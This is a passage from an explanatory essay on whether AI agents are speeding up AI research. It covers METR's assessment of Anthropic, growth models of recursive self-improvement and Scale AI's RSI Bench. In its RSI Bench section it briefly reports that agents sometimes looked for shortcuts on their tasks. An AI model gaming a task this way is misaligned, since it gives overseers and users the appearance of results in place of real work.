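Patel's comparison works best for research that avoids these problems. An agent that rewrites training software to run faster, for instance, can check that the output is the same and measure the time saved within minutes. The comparison works less well for a new pre-training method whose value appears only after weeks of training on thousands of chips. Ten thousand agents can divide up the thinking about such a method, but they still have to wait for the training run to finish.

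AI agents could save time by choosing better experiments. A laboratory might use RL to train this skill by rewarding an agent when the experiments it chooses lead to a better model. The laboratory would have to run those experiments before giving each reward, so the agent would have far fewer attempts to learn from than a model that practises with Lean.

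## Anthropic in 2026: AI speeding up AI research

Outsiders can rarely tell how much AI agents help with the research behind the next model, because laboratories keep the data private. In 2026, Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examine some of this data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's assessment, published on 5 November. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

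METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

### A steeper line on Anthropic's index

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models soon approach the maximum score on any single benchmark, so the index combines many. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can score a model from whichever benchmarks the model has taken. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

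Analysts look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores from an earlier period and another to the scores from a later period, then comparing the slopes. For example, if scores rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio of the slopes would be 1.9. METR found that ratio, which means Anthropic's progress in the past year would have taken roughly two years at the earlier rate.

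| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its own models the better guide. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so they are less able to distinguish between the newest models.

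The mix of tasks may matter too. The blog essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* guesses that Anthropic's index contains more programming and agent tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch's public index depends more on mathematics. If so, Anthropic's index better tracks the skills that AI research needs, but it also favours the tasks that laboratories can most easily train on.

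A single jump can also make the line steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and was otherwise unchanged. Scores for models that Anthropic uses internally weaken that interpretation. With the latest of these included, the estimate rose from about 1.7, in an Anthropic system card, to METR's 1.9.

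A straight line on a capability index corresponds roughly to exponential growth in the underlying computing power and algorithmic efficiency. METR's result is therefore evidence that this growth sped up. Two straight lines can't show whether the growth rate is still rising, as it would in a self-amplifying loop.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has become twice as fast, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

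The 80% figure is a judgment. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

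Publishing the evidence might not resolve the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain. METR also disclosed weaknesses in the process. Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, and one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

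### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate the speed-up and to play it down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing what could be the largest share sale ever, and a product that helps improve itself appeals to investors. But in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down, and the company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

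Anthropic reaches that threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Based on the public version, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

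In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

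Anthropic has also published figures on how its staff use Claude:

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much (second quarter) |
| Merged code written by Claude | a few percent (before February 2025) | over 80% (May) |
| Speed-up of a small AI training program | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May) |
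| Claude's next research step beats the researcher's, at moments when the researcher went off course | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April) |

The figures are strongest on work with a clear goal. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program four times as fast, although the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Anthropic chose the moments in the last row because the researcher's decision had turned out badly. It also chose a second set in which the researcher had made a strong choice, and Claude's suggestion was better in only about 20% of those. Because Anthropic selected both sets by the quality of the researcher's choice, neither result shows whether Claude or the researchers have better judgment overall. The rise from 51% to 64% does suggest that newer models choose better next steps than older ones.

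In one open-ended project, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the performance gap between training with poor supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, which cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

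It is harder to say how much faster all this makes research. Anthropic itself considers eightfold code output almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that it still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's output, provided the code is as good as before. As an illustration, suppose that output depends equally on code and on everything else:

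research output = √(code × other work)

Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic's engineers now use Claude to build exploratory tools and make long-postponed repairs that they would otherwise have skipped. If this extra code is less valuable than the code they used to write, research grows by less than the formula implies.

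Staff estimates are even less reliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research employees was that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that the company had counted a missing response as a negative answer.

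Controlled experiments have also become difficult to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's earlier trial, in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers about 20% slower. A follow-up gave no reliable result, partly because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the trial would underestimate the gain.

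OpenAI, which also sells coding agents, has published less favorable figures on their use in its own research. Working without help, agents completed 46% of its research tasks lasting two to four hours. Neither company has published a direct measurement of how much faster its models improve because of AI.

### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training compute still contributes only one, algorithms must contribute three to raise the total from two to four, so they have to improve three times as fast as before.

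Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally, which gives

speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If the budget for experiments grows only at its usual pace, a threefold speed-up requires nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a speed-up of two to three times for algorithms, which implies four to nine times as much labour. She raises her labour estimate for today to perhaps ten times, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner and each new one then takes more work.

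This is a bigger gain than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Cotra compares it to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same idea to define a fourfold gain, and calls even that very unlikely for the Anthropic models of the time.

The result depends heavily on how much progress has sped up. The table applies the same arithmetic to METR's different estimates. The calculation assumes that AI caused the whole acceleration and that algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally.

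| Overall speed-up | Speed-up of algorithms | Speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold gain, surprisingly close to her estimate of tenfold. EconoTimes reports that the staff figures came from Slack polls, which METR gave little weight because staff had put little thought into their answers. An overall speed-up of 1.4 times would need only about a threefold gain in labour, which would be much easier to reconcile with Redwood Research's doubts.

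### When the loop speeds up

Even a tenfold gain for researchers does not guarantee that progress will keep accelerating. That depends on whether better AI helps research faster than further discoveries become harder. Economists describe this with a simple model:

growth rate of S = k × E^λ × S^(−β)

- S is the level of the software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute.
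- E is research effort.
- λ (lambda) sets how much additional effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.
- k is a constant.

While people do the research, E grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. If AI does the research, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. In the simplest case, E is proportional to S, so the formula becomes

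growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress slows, even though the number of AI researchers keeps growing. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. In the following examples, λ is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | β = 0.3 | β = 0.8 | β = 1.3 |
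|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Time to improve 32-fold | 34 months | 5 years | 11 years |

When β is 0.3, the formula implies that software passes every finite level within 41 months, so some limit outside the model would have to take effect before then. When β is 1.3, the loop fades, but software still improves 32-fold in 11 years without any growth in compute.

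Past growth gives a rough way to compare λ with β. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the additional effort must have exactly offset the growing difficulty. In that case

λ / β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

According to the test described in Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the loop should accelerate if algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown.

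The answer is sensitive to the estimate of how fast research effort grew. The compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. If research effort doubled each year over that period, λ/β would be about 1.3 and the loop would accelerate. If effort tripled each year, the ratio would be about 0.8 and the loop would fade. Nobody has a precise measure of research effort, which includes researchers' skill and experimental compute as well as headcount.

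Most published estimates put the whole loop below the break-even point. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still too weak to sustain itself but getting stronger. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that it would need to be five to ten times stronger. For example, a loop with a fifth of the necessary strength would turn a 10% gain into a further 2%, then 0.4%, and so on. The total gain would be useful but would soon level off at 12.5%.

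### Experiments as a bottleneck

The model above assumes that AI researchers can replace every input to research, but better software does not build data centres. If research effort depends equally on labour and experiments, and the compute for experiments stays fixed, then E grows only with the square root of S:

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ/2 − β)

In the example with β at 0.3, the loop still accelerates, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last instead of 71%. With β at 0.8, growth that was steadily exponential now slows, with each doubling taking about a third longer than the last.

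Even this formula may be too optimistic, because it assumes that more labour can always make up for fewer experiments. Some ideas need a long training run, which extra AI researchers can't replace. There may also be a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI argues that the technology for dividing work among researchers may matter much more once automation lets research effort grow extremely quickly.

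Research could still speed up because laboratories keep buying chips, AI researchers may choose better experiments, and more efficient software makes many experiments cheaper. Lorica writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't judge this finding because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

### The case for a fast loop

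METR measured one speed-up, and Cotra asks what happens if it compounds, with better AI speeding up researchers further so that they build still better AI sooner. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything.

The main difficulty comes from her own argument about labour. Ideas become harder to find, so researchers need a steadily larger boost from AI just to keep progress at twice its old rate. For the acceleration to continue, AI has to improve fast enough to outweigh this effect, meaning λ must exceed β.

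Mowshowitz considers the extrapolation plausible and notes that the speed-up arrived several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. He reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. Everyone who wrote the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is the estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, so their forecast adds little independent support for that estimate.

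Anthropic thinks AI research will probably become substantially automated while people continue to set its direction. It considers a stall unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has yet stopped rising. It answers the objection that AI lacks judgment about what to work on by arguing that AI research seldom depends on brilliant insights. Most progress, it says, comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Dwarkesh Patel makes much the same argument based on AI's success in mathematics.

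Anthropic expects each researcher to direct far more work than before, even if Claude never acquires good research judgment. But it has already found that faster coding moves the bottleneck elsewhere. Its engineers now struggle to review all the code, and its staff have more ideas than they can pursue. If coding took up half of researchers' time, even instant coding would only double their overall speed.

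### The case for a lossy loop

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that models are becoming central to AI development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. Lambert argues that recursive self-improvement works only if models can keep improving their successors, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and the loop doesn't lose efficiency as it runs.

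Lambert expects losses because agents are best at improving one number, such as a model's error in predicting text, while good researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, he says over 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. He also expects more repetition as developers add agents. In the growth model, repetition lowers λ and the growing complexity of the systems raises β.

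He wrote this in March, seven months before METR finished its assessment, and he predicted a year or more of rapid progress, so the acceleration METR found doesn't contradict him yet. It does make linear progress in the future less likely, since progress has sped up while the systems became more complex.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) explains how agents could produce a large gain that soon fades. An agent that improves an algorithm is like a robot that picks every apple up to a certain height. The first harvest is large and may include apples that people had missed, but after that the same robot finds little, while a taller one would find more. The loop sustains itself only if each harvest helps researchers build a robot tall enough to gather another at least as valuable.

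On this view, a laboratory that starts using much better agents should see a burst of progress, then a slowdown until the next generation of agents arrives. METR's data cover only about a year after the acceleration began and could include one or more such bursts. Under this model, progress would keep accelerating only if the range of work agents can do grew faster than good ideas became scarce.

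Naam agrees with Cotra that better AI may be necessary just to maintain the pace, and with most participants that AI already helps to improve itself. He argued in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's finding weakens that argument, though a rate that has doubled once is still far from runaway acceleration. His estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak is about how much each improvement in AI adds to the next, which METR did not measure. Naam accepts that he may be wrong and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

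### What agents achieve alone

On 2 December, Scale AI's research group published a test of how well agents improve the methods that produce language models. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks in ten areas of AI research, from choosing training data to designing networks. About 60 researchers contributed to the tasks.

1. The agent receives code, data, models and a method that already works.
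2. It changes the method, runs experiments and checks its progress as often as it likes, using at most 12 hours on one H100 chip or the equivalent.
3. It submits a method, instructions for reproducing it and a summary.
4. The grader scores the submission on a hidden test.

The score is the share of the gap between the starting method and a perfect result that the agent closes:

score = (agent's result − starting result) / (best possible result − starting result)

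If the starting method solves 11% of problems and the agent's method solves 74%, the agent has closed 71% of the gap to 100% (63 of 89 points). An agent that makes the method worse gets a negative score. Each of 13 models tried every task three times.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing an average of 29.7% of the gap, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%. Agents made progress on infrastructure and post-training, but they often stopped too early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not arrived.

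A perfect result is often unattainable, especially when the measure is error in predicting text, because nobody can predict every next word. A method that saved a laboratory half its training compute might lower that error only slightly and get a low score, so the scores don't mean that agents are less than a third as good as human researchers. Scores are also rising. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

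RSI Bench and METR's assessment can both be right because they measure different things. RSI Bench tests an agent working alone on a small budget, while METR assessed a company where experienced researchers direct many agents and have far more compute. Those researchers can make up for what the agents lack by choosing promising ideas and stopping bad ones. One Anthropic employee said that people have the ideas, and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

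METR also reports, consistent with the benchmark, that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggest this could change soon. Before AI can do this, a laboratory can still double its speed if engineering takes up enough of its researchers' time. But as agents take over that engineering, the work that still needs people increasingly limits the speed, and pre-training research appears to be a large part of that work.

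Higher scores on RSI Bench would not be enough to show that agents could run the loop alone, because its tasks come with a goal, a working method and a score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same point about research benchmarks in general, which cover narrow tasks with results that are easy to check. To build a successor without people, agents would also have to decide which problems are worth solving and predict which results from small experiments will hold in a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.
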